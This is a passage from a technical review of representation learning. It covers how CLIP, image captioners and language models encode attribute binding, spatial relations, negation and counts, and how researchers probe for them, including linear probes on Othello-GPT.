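where δ, p and q are constants. The same expression describes a blue cube and a red ball. Kang and colleagues conclude that no linear map or learned scoring rule can repair CLIP, because two different scenes have the same vector.

If that were true of the real CLIP, no probe could have found the binding. The proof depends on assumptions that go beyond what the task requires. To recognise objects, a picture of a cube and a ball only has to be closer to "cube" than to "tree". Its vector can therefore also contain a small component that is positive for one pairing of colours and negative for the other, which a linear map can amplify. The proof excludes such a component by assuming that the encoder picks the single best vector for recognising objects and that a colour moves every object's vector in the same way. Kang and colleagues added random noise to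 the vectors and found that the two pairings still had a cosine similarity of about 1. But random noise does not consistently encode the pairing, and vectors with a similarity of about 1 can still differ in a way that a probe can detect.

In the supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?*, a fine-tuned CLIP scored 25.5% on a test of spatial relations where guessing gives 25%. A small network that received both the image and caption vectors scored 25.4%. Both were trained on about 20,000 examples or fewer, so their failure does not prove that the vectors lack spatial information. Koishigarina and colleagues report that their linear map improves on spatial relations when its training data include them.

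Kang and colleagues raised accuracy on the same spatial test from 30.5% to as much as 63.7% by keeping the individual patches and words. They computed the similarity between every patch and every word, then trained a small network on the resulting table, with fixed codes for words such as "above". Much of the spatial arrangement is evidently easier to recover before CLIP reduces the picture and the caption to one vector each.

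### The training data as the cause

Another explanation is that the same architecture could learn to bind attributes to objects from the right data. Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) tested this in *CLIP Won't Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why* by training small CLIP models on pictures of one or two handwritten digits that vary in colour, size, rotation and three other attributes. They estimated realistic settings for their data from 100 captioned web images. The test again swaps an attribute between the two digits, and it counts only cases where the model recognises the attribute.

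With realistic data, accuracy was between 50% and 54% for all six attributes. A larger model and larger batches raised it to 74% for rotation but only to 55% for colour. With the best data, the larger model reached 98–100% for every attribute. This result also contradicts, at least for two digits, the claim that a shared space cannot represent binding.

The contrastive loss explains why the best data work better than realistic data. In the best data, neither digit stands out and both appear in every picture and caption, so a model cannot match a picture to its caption by one digit alone. In the realistic data, one digit is often in the centre and the caption always mentions it first, so a model can match pictures and captions by that digit and ignore the other. Binding suffered badly when more than 75% of pictures had such a digit, and over 90% of the web images that the researchers examined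 had at least one object that stood out.

The models got better at binding as captions named more attributes per digit, up to about 3.5, and then got worse. Gurung and colleagues suspect that a long list of attributes identifies a picture even if nothing links each attribute to its digit. The models recognised colour easily but needed more favourable data to bind it than to bind most other attributes, probably because the colours and digits in a picture were usually enough to identify the picture, even without information about which colour belonged to which digit.

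Digits on a grid are much simpler than photographs, and Gurung and colleagues measured only how well their models matched pictures with captions. Their models may have encoded binding in each vector separately, as the real CLIP does. The two findings are compatible because picture and caption vectors can each retain binding in their own format, and making the formats agree does little to reduce the training loss on natural data.

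### Hard negatives

If useful negatives are rare, researchers can write their own. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, using captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or verbs as negatives. They also put similar photographs in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 71% on attributes and 81% on relations, up from CLIP's 62% and 63%. They found no substantial loss on other tasks.

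Later tests are less favourable. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) compared many such models on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++. In SugarCrepe, the model must pick the correct caption from two. SugarCrepe++ has two differently worded correct captions, and the model must score both higher than the wrong one. Guessing gives 50% on SugarCrepe and 33% on SugarCrepe++. The table shows accuracy on the parts of these tests where the wrong caption swaps words, and on ImageNet image classification.

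| Model | SugarCrepe, exchanged words | SugarCrepe++, exchanged words | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 62.7% | 45.7% | 63.3% |
| NegCLIP | 75.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |
| CE-CLIP | 74.9% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| SigLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.7% | 49.8% | 75.9% |
| SigLIP, phrase-level losses | 73.1% | 55.2% | 73.5% |

CE-CLIP, which also trains on edited captions, does almost as well as NegCLIP on SugarCrepe but scores at chance on SugarCrepe++. It seems to have learned to detect a certain kind of edit or wording. NegCLIP's gain is more robust, but it loses almost 8 points on ImageNet. In the digit experiments, adding hard negatives to realistic data raised colour binding from 50% to 77%, while better data without hard negatives reached 95%.

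A model trained on captions with swapped words may also fail on other kinds of error. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, took short correct descriptions of COCO photographs, such as "a dog", and added a plausible but wrong detail, such as a skateboard under the dog. CLIP scored the shorter, correct description higher in only 40.6% of cases, and in 32.9% when the wrong detail was a relation. A bag-of-words model would behave similarly, since the added words often fit the scene. CLIP may also favour longer descriptions because they look more like its training captions.

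The linear map of Koishigarina and colleagues scored 48.8% on this test, no better than ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. NegCLIP scored 56.5%, so its success with swapped words evidently carries over only in part.

### Losses for parts of a caption

Kargi and colleagues got better results by training on parts of captions. A language model splits each caption into phrases and writes a wrong version of each, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". Training then pushes the picture's vector closer to the correct phrase than to the wrong one or to phrases from other pictures. Combined with NegCLIP's negatives, this raised accuracy on wrong details to 69.3%.

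Most of the gain depends on the matched wrong phrases. Accuracy was 51.0% with phrases alone and rose to 68.3% when their wrong versions were added, even without NegCLIP's negatives. This is consistent with the worked example, since "brown horse" and "white horse" differ only in colour. However, the same procedure wrote the wrong phrases for training and the wrong details for the test. Across 16 other tests of similar abilities, the full method averaged 57.8%, compared with 55.3% for NegCLIP and 52.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. Average accuracy at classifying pictures fell from CLIP's 63.6% to 59.9%.

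Pham and colleagues train with phrases but don't write any wrong ones. They reason that a long caption is easy to match from a few of its words, but "a red couch" is harder to match without binding "red" to "couch", because many pictures contain a couch or something red. The other pictures in the batch therefore serve as hard negatives. As the table shows, this improved SigLIP on both tests but lowered its ImageNet score by 2.4 points. The model also got better at finding the right caption for a photograph. Kargi and colleagues saw almost no benefit from phrases alone, but they used a different base model and different captions, and sampled only two phrases per picture at each step.

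Pham and colleagues also blame pooling, which they say destroys all links between attributes and objects. They therefore added a second loss that lets each phrase select the relevant patches before pooling. Adding the phrases had already raised the average on SugarCrepe from 81.7% to 85.3%, and the second loss raised it only to 85.6%. The probes on CLIP's pooled vectors also show that pooling doesn't have to destroy these links.

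These methods mainly improve the match between a picture's single vector and a caption, but generative vision-language models usually don't use that vector. Pham and colleagues built two such models with the LLaVA recipe, one with the original SigLIP encoder and one with theirs. Their encoder raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on SugarCrepe and 1.6 on SugarCrepe++.

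## Does captioning make explicit what contrastive training leaves out?

When a contrastive model trains on a picture with the caption "three dogs", the number matters only if another caption in the batch fits the picture in everything but the number. A captioner has to predict the word "three" whatever else is in the batch. Captioning should therefore teach a model any concept that captions mention, including those that contrastive training may not require, but it can't teach the many concepts that captions omit.

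### The loss on each word

Suppose a captioner has recognised the dogs in an image but not their number, and that among dog captions starting with a number, half start with "two", a quarter with "three" and a quarter with "four". When the correct word is "three", the captioner's loss on that word is −log 0.25 ≈ 1.39, and encoding the count could remove all of it. In the contrastive example with one useful negative per thousand batches, encoding the count lowered the average loss by only about 0.0007. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the captioning loss adds up many words and is larger overall, but the first is more than a thousand times the second.

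A captioner's softmax covers the whole vocabulary at every position. Whenever a caption contains "three", the words "two" and "four" compete with it, so the caption supplies its own hard negatives.

Captioning encourages binding in the same way. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue ball, and captions can mention either object first. After "a red", a model that encodes both colours and both shapes but not how they pair up gives "cube" and "ball" a probability of 0.5 each, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that also encodes the pairing has a loss of 0. The rest of the caption, "and a blue ball", adds no loss for either model, because only one colour and one shape remain.

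Later words are often easy to guess even without the picture. After "a man riding a wave on a", the word "surfboard" is likely whatever the image shows. The most that the image can lower the expected loss at word wₜ is

I(wₜ; image | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

the information that the image adds about the word once the earlier words are known. Summed over all the words, these terms equal I(caption; image), the total information that the caption and the image share. Encoding a fact therefore lowers the loss where the caption first reveals it, but not again where a later word merely repeats it.

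Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, reasoned that the first words of a caption train the vision encoder more strongly than later ones, because earlier words help the model predict later ones. They tried a variant called CapPa, which predicts all the words at once from the image alone in 75% of training examples. This removes the help from earlier words, but in the example of the cube and the ball it also removes the benefit of encoding which colour goes with which shape. If the model predicts the first shape without seeing the colour before it, "cube" and "ball" are equally likely whichever of them is red.

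### A matched comparison from 2023

Tschannen and colleagues trained captioners and contrastive models for nine passes over the same billion web images and their alt-text, the descriptions that websites attach to images. The vision encoders had the same design, and the complete models were similar in size (192 and 197 million parameters) and used similar amounts of compute. The table shows how often each model scored the correct caption above the incorrect one in SugarCrepe, where guessing gives 50%. The captioner's score is the probability it assigns to the caption, and the contrastive model's score is the caption's similarity to the image.

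| Change in the wrong caption | Captioner | CapPa | Contrastive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object replaced | 91.1% | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| Attribute replaced | 88.3% | 88.7% | 84.6% |
| Relation replaced | 85.2% | 84.4% | 67.1% |
| Objects swapped | 79.3% | 80.5% | 61.0% |
| Attributes swapped | 88.7% | 85.7% | 65.5% |
| Object added | 98.6% | 98.8% | 86.4% |
| Attribute added | 99.3% | 99.4% | 77.5% |

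On the two swap tests together, the captioner scores 84.0% and the contrastive model 63.2%. A far larger contrastive model, OpenCLIP G/14, reaches 68.6%. The smaller contrastive model outscores the captioner only when the wrong caption replaces an object, which a model can detect without using word order. CapPa does 3 points worse than the plain captioner on swapped attributes but 1 point better on swapped objects, so these scores give only weak support to the argument about pairing.

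A decoder can also do well on such tests without the image. On ARO, the benchmark from Yuksekgonul and colleagues that includes "the grass is eating the horse", the captioner scored 88.9% on attributes, 86.6% on relations and about 99% on word order, while the contrastive model scored between 37% and 53%. But a decoder that Tschannen and colleagues trained on the captions alone scored 83.7%, 86.2% and almost 99%. The image added about 5 points for attributes and less than 1 for relations, so the captioner's ARO scores are mostly evidence that it has learned which sentences are plausible.

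SugarCrepe was designed to remove such clues, and Tschannen and colleagues state that a model without the image does no better than chance on it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) later contradicted this. Models with larger language components still preferred the right caption in about 65% of the replacement and swap items when given an unrelated picture. The average excludes items with added objects and attributes because the text alone decides them. The captioner's 99% on added details is therefore not evidence about vision, and its lead on swapped words may also come partly from language.

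SugarCrepe also tests whole models, not just their vision encoders. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP's picture vectors can contain binding information that its similarity score doesn't use. To compare the encoders more directly, Tschannen and colleagues froze them and trained a new text decoder on each. The captioner's encoder led by 62.2% to 56.5% on questions about text in pictures, but only by 68.2% to 66.7% on VQAv2, a general set of questions about photographs, and by 55.0% to 54.8% on GQA, which asks about objects, attributes and relations. With larger encoders, CapPa's lead on GQA was 3 points. These tests differ from SugarCrepe, but they suggest that much of the 21-point gap on swapped words comes from how the models compare a picture with a caption.

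### Linear probes and attention-based readouts

Captioners trail contrastive models by more under a linear probe than under a more flexible readout. Tschannen and colleagues trained several readouts on the frozen encoders to classify ImageNet pictures. A linear probe on the average patch vector was 77.7% accurate for the captioner and 80.2% for the contrastive model. With an attention-based readout, the accuracies were 81.6% and 82.6%. For the larger encoders, the gap between CapPa and the contrastive model shrank from 1.2 points to 0.1.

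An attention-based readout learns which patches to use. In simplified form, it compares each patch vector xᵢ with a learned vector q and computes

v = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, with aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ).

Patches that show the object can receive large weights and the background small ones. Adding a hidden layer to the probe on the average vector hardly narrowed the gap (78.5% against 80.9%). The captioner therefore does poorly under the linear probe mainly because the patches are averaged, not because the probe is restricted to a weighted sum.

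The two losses explain this difference. The contrastive model in this study matched captions with the average patch vector, so training directly favoured categories that a linear readout could recover from that average. The captioner's decoder attends to individual patches and can use different ones for each word, so its loss doesn't require the average to be readable. Captioning can therefore leave a concept present and used but less explicit in the average, and probes on the average may underrate encoders trained this way. These results cover only object categories, so they don't show whether the same is true of count, position or orientation.

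However, captioners do not always score lower than contrastive models under linear probes. Feng, Wei and Owens (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Captioning for Visual Feature Learning*, trained CLIP, an ordinary captioner and a masked diffusion captioner on the same data. The masked diffusion captioner hides a random share of the caption's words, at least half, and predicts them from the image and the visible words, so the amount of help it gets from other words does not depend on a word's position. The table shows the average accuracy of linear probes on five image datasets for the smallest encoder.

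| Training captions | CLIP | Captioner | Masked diffusion captioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million from the web | 71.7% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| 10 million rewritten by a language model | 69.7% | 76.3% | 74.6% |

The rewritten captions are longer and more descriptive. A contrastive model can do its task without much of this detail, while a captioner is trained to predict all of it. Small batches may also have lowered CLIP's score on the rewritten captions, since doubling the batch size raised it to 70.9%.

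The masked diffusion captioner scored 78.5% on SugarCrepe's swapped-word test, the ordinary captioner 76.9% and CLIP 61.3%. But the masked diffusion captioner scored only 75.2% with a different method of estimating a caption's probability. In these experiments, the content of the captions mattered more than whether the model predicted their words from left to right.

### Encoders that also learn from locations

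Recent encoders often combine several losses. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) kept a form of contrastive training in which the model classifies each image-caption pair in a batch as a match or a mismatch. They added a decoder trained to write the caption, predict the coordinates of a box around whatever a phrase describes, and describe the contents of a given box. For the last fifth of training, they also added two losses that need only images.

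Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues tested how well the encoders preserve location by freezing them and training a six-layer decoder to find the object that a phrase refers to. On RefCOCO, a standard test of this ability, the large SigLIP 2 encoder reached 86.0% and the original SigLIP 67.3%. A plain captioner reached 60.6% and CapPa 64.2%, both below the original SigLIP. LocCa, which trains on captions and bounding boxes without a contrastive loss, did best with 88.3%.

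Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the boxes. Captioning alone did not make objects easier to locate, but adding their coordinates to the text the model had to predict did. Because the readout had six layers, the result shows that a decoder can recover location more easily, but it doesn't show that location is explicit. A box gives no direct information about which way an object faces, which may help explain why orientation remained weak in the driving scenes even for Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL, which use SigLIP 2 encoders.

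Teams disagree about whether the contrastive loss is still worth including. *OpenVision 2* (2025) drops it, trains on captions alone, and describes this as often the better choice. *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026) reports that on chest X-rays, captioning whole images beats contrastive training on most tasks, but that the ranking depends on whether each loss applies to the whole image or to regions.

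### The gap after joint training

An encoder's pretraining objective matters much less once the encoder has been trained together with a language model. Brown and colleagues pretrained the same 0.4-billion-parameter encoder in different ways, using equal compute and the same pool of images. They attached each resulting encoder to an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained the two together on text and captioned pictures. Total compute, including the encoder's pretraining, was the same in every case.

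| Encoder's pretraining | ImageNet linear probe before joint training | SugarCrepe, replaced or swapped words | Same items with an unrelated picture | Vision-centric questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 73.0% | 78.8% | 64.7% | 50.2% |
| Captioning | 72.0% | 78.4% | 64.3% | 53.3% |
| CapPa | 69.6% | 78.9% | 64.4% | 50.1% |
| Images only | 61.5% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| None | – | 78.9% | 64.7% | 51.1% |

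The captioner's large lead on SugarCrepe has disappeared. But joint training is itself a form of captioning, because the model predicts the text that follows each picture and adjusts the encoder accordingly. So the contrastively pretrained encoder was trained on captioning too. The result is consistent with captioning teaching a model what contrastive training leaves out, and implies this can happen late in training. When Brown and colleagues kept the contrastive encoder frozen during joint training, its average score on 16 sets of questions about pictures was 45.5% instead of 47.5%.

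Captioning still led contrastive pretraining by 3 points on the vision-centric questions, which include counting and spatial relations. But with a 4-billion-parameter language model, it led by only 0.3 points (48.4% against 48.1%), and an encoder without any pretraining scored 54.0%.

The ImageNet probe scores also predicted little about later performance. The encoder pretrained only on images had the lowest probe score but the highest scores on SugarCrepe and the vision-centric questions. Apparently, how explicitly an encoder represents object categories before joint training is a poor guide to what a language model can learn to extract from it.

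### What people leave out of captions

Under either objective, a model can't learn from a caption what the caption doesn't mention. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated how often captions state spatial relations, counts, negations and the order of events. They searched several collections for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before", then checked 100 matches for each category by hand, because a caption like "Jeans under $25" contains "under" but no spatial relation. The table gives the estimated share of texts that express each concept.

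| Training text | Spatial relation | Count | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B, web captions | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. These are rough estimates because the keyword lists were short. The negation list, for instance, included only "not" and "n't", so it missed "no" and "without". *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a figure of at most 0.7% for negation in captions, which is still very low.

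Kamath and colleagues explain the omissions with pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers follow unstated maxims, such as giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who posts a photograph of a cat and a dog will rarely write "a cat left of a dog", because that would make the arrangement seem more important than it usually is, and because it is unclear whose left is meant. "A group of cats" is easier to write than "six cats" and usually just as useful. "There are no parrots" is true of most photographs, but people have no reason to write it unless someone expected parrots. Negative statements also take people longer to process.

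The result is reporting bias, meaning that captions omit what seems obvious or irrelevant. Text written by language models has gaps too. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and Kamath and colleagues found that many of the apparent counts and spatial relations in that text were wrong. They did not measure how often captions mention the direction an object faces, but the same maxims suggest that people would seldom mention it without a reason.

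### Why CLIP scores below chance on negation

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on multiple-choice questions about the four concepts. People score 100% on all four. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table does not show what current systems can do.

| Model | Spatial relation | Count | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 11.1% | 25% | 50% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
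| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

CLIP's low score on negation follows from the design of the questions. For a picture of a round red wooden table, the options might be a table that is "not round", "not red", "not wooden" or "not metal". A model that ignores "not" picks the attribute that best fits the picture, which is one of the three wrong answers, so it scores lower the better it recognises attributes. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP, whose accuracy on negation was roughly 100% minus its accuracy at recognising the same attributes without the negation.

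CLIP's text encoder does represent the negation, though. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write a negated version of each of 4,000 COCO captions. A linear classifier on the vector at the caption's last token distinguished the negated captions from the originals with at least 99% accuracy at layer 4. The classifier was most accurate in the middle layers.

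A classifier could achieve this by detecting words such as "not" and "without", so the result does not show that the vector specifies what is absent. Steering provides some evidence that the classifier's direction affects retrieval. When Sammani and colleagues shifted the activations for negated search queries along this direction at every layer, the share of queries for which CLIP's top result from 25,000 photographs both fitted the description and lacked the excluded item rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by another vision-language model. Fine-tuning CLIP on 12 million examples with negation had achieved 53.1%. The presence of a negation is therefore explicit in CLIP's text encoder, but without steering or fine-tuning, CLIP makes little use of it when matching captions with pictures.

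### Can more data and larger models make up for it?

Kamath and colleagues argue that scale alone will not fix these weaknesses, because people leave out the same things however many captions they write. They tested 32 versions of CLIP that differed in model size, number of training captions (80 million to 2 billion) and length of training. More computing power sharply reduced errors on ImageNet but did not reduce them on spatial relations or the order of events. The error rate on negation fell very slightly but remained about 87%. Counting improved, but the trend suggests that reaching human accuracy would require several orders of magnitude more computing power. Adding captions translated from other languages did not help overall.

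All 32 models are contrastive, however, so the curves cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the loss. Kamath and colleagues note that a contrastive model can ignore these words even when captions contain them. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) likewise attributes the failure on negation to how such models compare pictures with text, as well as to scarce data. A captioner trained on the same 2 billion captions might improve faster.

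How often a concept appears in the training text does not fully predict the scores either. Counts are more than three times as common in LLaVA-1.5's data as in LAION, but LLaVA-1.5-13B counts less accurately than CLIP ViT-H/14. The photographs in the counting test came from LAION, which may have given CLIP an advantage.

Several models with undisclosed training data come close to human accuracy on spatial relations. This may be due to scale, to data chosen to teach the skill, or to both, and we can't tell which from the scores. Qwen2-VL-7B reaches 98.3% with only 7 billion parameters, so a very large model isn't necessary. Molmo's data, by contrast, are public. Its annotators were asked to mention positions and counts, and it does much better on both than LLaVA-1.5.

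Negation is the hardest of the four concepts for nearly every generative model in the table, and GPT-4o scored below chance on it. *Evaluating and Enhancing Negation Comprehension in Remote Sensing MLLMs* (2026) also reports large drops on questions with negation in a separate test of 20 generative models. But o1, which reasons step by step before it answers, scored 64.7%. A generative model can learn what "not" means from ordinary text. To judge "the table is not metal", it then only has to recognise from the picture whether the table is metal. Reporting bias in captions therefore limits such a model less than it limits CLIP. The claim that scale cannot help is well supported for contrastive models trained on web captions but unproven for generative models.

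### Asking for what people omit

If people leave concepts out of captions because they see no reason to mention them, asking for those concepts should make them appear more often. Kamath and colleagues had annotators write captions for the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. One set was COCO's original instructions, and another asked for negations, counts, spatial relations and statements about before or after. The share of captions containing a negation was 2% with the original instructions and 52% with the set that asked for all four concepts. Statements about before or after rose from 2% to 44%, counts from 23% to 39%, and spatial relations from 8% to 14%.

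Asking for a concept mainly made that concept more common. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and for PixMo, the caption collection behind Molmo, ask for counts and positions, and they produced more of both, but few negations and almost no statements about time. Requiring annotators to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions made counts and spatial relations about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or a statement about what came before or after.

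Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set this way. Instead, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on about 26,000 existing examples, 39% of which involved counting. Its accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same amount of its usual training data. The additional counting examples were questions and answers, so the experiment did not test captions written under the new instructions. It also did not cover negation.

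## What does next-token prediction make explicit in language models?

A language model, like a captioner, learns only from what people write. But in a long text, an unstated fact can still affect many later words. A film reviewer may never state whether they liked the film, yet their opinion influences the review's adjectives, comparisons and last line. A model that infers this opinion early predicts all of these better.

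Suppose half of all reviewers liked a film. After the words "The ending left me", those who liked it write "delighted" 90% of the time and "bored" 10% of the time, and those who disliked it do the reverse. A model that has not inferred whether the reviewer liked the film gives each word a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A model that has inferred this has an average loss of 0.33, and its loss is also lower at every later word that depends on whether the reviewer liked the film.

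More generally, the loss penalises a model for treating two contexts alike only if the probabilities of the words that follow them differ, however different the situations they describe. This explains why a concept becomes worth encoding, but not what form the encoding takes. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), it is still not fully understood why these representations are so broadly useful.

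### From word scores to directions

Let h(c) be the model's vector for the context c, and w_v its stored vector for the token v. Because the scores that enter the softmax are inner products of these vectors, any two words a and b satisfy

log [ p(a | c) / p(b | c) ] = h(c) · (w_a − w_b).

If a is "delighted" and b is "bored", the left side is log 9 ≈ 2.2 when the reviewer liked the film and −2.2 when they didn't. The difference between the two stored vectors is therefore a linear probe for the verdict, with a threshold at zero.

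That probe works just before "delighted" or "bored". To count as explicit, the verdict must also be readable elsewhere, such as after "The acting was", where the next word could be "superb" or "wooden". Nothing so far requires the difference between "superb" and "wooden" to point in the same direction as the difference between "delighted" and "bored".

The loss also doesn't fully determine the model's activations. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that even ideal training determines the vectors at best up to an invertible linear map. A linear probe can compensate for such a map, but the map may change the angles between directions. According to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), even a perfect predictor's activations can vary in directions that the output layer ignores. A probe on the last layer could find a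 concept in those directions that has no effect on the model's next-word prediction.

### One direction for every context

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why word pairs might share a direction. It describes the world by a list of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, and assumes that every next token corresponds to exactly one combination of values. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The context influences the next token only through the concepts it fixes.

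The first reason concerns odds. Suppose the odds of female to male are the same number K in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts. If f(d) is the vector for such a context and g gives the stored vector for each word, then

f(d) · (g(queen) − g(king)) = log K = f(d) · (g(woman) − g(man)).

Two vectors that have the same inner product with every f(d) can differ only in directions perpendicular to all of them. The two gender differences are therefore identical within the space these context vectors span. The assumption holds if concepts are independent, but in real text the odds of "he" and "she" vary with the subject. Jiang and colleagues consider the assumption restrictive.

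The second reason is the way gradient descent handles impossible words. A context that fixes gender as female should give "king" a probability of zero, which a softmax only approaches as the scores grow without limit. Let f₁ be the vector for a context that implies "female", f₀ the vector for one that implies "male", and v the difference between a female and a male word. In simplified form, the loss on v is

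exp(−f₁ · v) + exp(f₀ · v).

No finite v minimises this loss, so training keeps lengthening v. The differences for king–queen and man–woman start in different places but have the same loss, and their starting points matter less as the differences grow. Jiang and colleagues prove that their directions converge. The proof covers one concept at a time and holds the context vectors fixed. A second theorem lets both kinds of vector change but requires particular starting values.

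In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for one concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. In Llama-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passage aligned best with word-level differences for related concepts, though less closely than in the simulations. Both the theory and this test concern the last layer, but most probing studies find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Using a different approach, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) finds that if the context nearly determines the concepts and other conditions hold, the activations linearly encode the logarithm of each concept's probability given the text.

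A concept's direction can also depend on context. Jiang and colleagues give an example with three concepts in which the model learns only what follows from the first two. The second concept then has a different direction depending on whether the first is on or off. If gender behaved this way, a probe trained on kings and queens might fail on men and women. More varied contexts separate the concepts, and in the simulations a large but incomplete set of contexts was often enough.

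Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how closely the directions from two contexts should align. They study a linear network trained on two concepts, such as shape and colour, and measure α, the cosine similarity between the shape direction for red objects and the one for blue objects. After long training,

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ is the strength of the exclusive-or of shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets. If both ratios are 0.25, α is 0.6. All else being equal, a probe trained on red objects that would make 2.3% errors on blue ones with perfect alignment would then make 11.5%.

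When each concept has clean labels, ν_y = 0 and alignment is perfect. Yang and colleagues point out that next-token prediction lacks such targets, because each target is a word sampled from many possible ones. We should therefore expect only partial alignment. However, the formula can't predict α for a real language model, because it assumes a linear network, squared error and symmetrical data.

They also prove that, in very wide two-layer networks, common non-linear functions weaken a positive alignment or leave it unchanged. The effect was similar in Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, where removing the non-linear function from the block just before the probed activations improved alignment for all 18 pairs of languages or similar bilingual concepts. Probe accuracy on new examples rose by only about one percentage point on average.

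### The Othello board

A board game allows a cleaner test, because researchers know the hidden state exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stands for the square where a player places a disc. The model received no rules, no board and no colours, but its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games cannot explain this, since a model that had seen no game with the opening move C5 still had an error rate of 0.02%.

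A model trained to predict Othello moves benefits from encoding the board, because the board determines which moves are legal. Yet linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty reached at most 79.6% accuracy, against 73.3% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 98.3%. Li and colleagues then edited the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. The model therefore seemed to encode and use the colours, but only implicitly, since linear probes could not recover them accurately.

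*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed the labels instead of the probe, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for mine, yours or empty was 99.6% accurate. These labels work because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour. Colour is an exclusive-or of owner and turn, which only the probe with a hidden layer can compute.

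Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations made the model predict moves as if a disc had been flipped. The predicted set of legal moves then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without any intervention and 0.12 with a more complicated edit through the non-linear probe. The model therefore represents ownership explicitly and uses it to predict moves, while colour remains implicit.

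The model's linear code must include flips, because tracking who placed each disc doesn't fully explain the linear probe's accuracy on ownership. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested a baseline that uses who placed every disc but ignores flips. It scored 81% on ownership, compared with 99% for the linear probe. On colour, the baseline scored 80%, higher than the 74% of the linear colour probe Garg evaluated.

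The choice of variable matters for quantities too. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. A probe would find a linear code for squared distance but a non-linear one for distance. The choice of unit can matter as well. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a puzzle with explicit constraints and finds linear features for the groups of cells that the constraints govern instead of one for each cell.

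### Accurate prediction without the expected world model

Othello-GPT does not always need the whole board to work out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, the model often had the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the complete board. Different boards can also allow the same moves, and the loss on that move does not reward the model for distinguishing them.

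*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use the board when they learn something new. The researchers fine-tuned models on small datasets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. A model that had organised its knowledge around the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often different answers for different boards. On giving the same answer for the same board, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71, where 1 is perfect. On giving different answers for different boards, training lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62. Training improved four other architectures on the first measure but also made them worse on the second.

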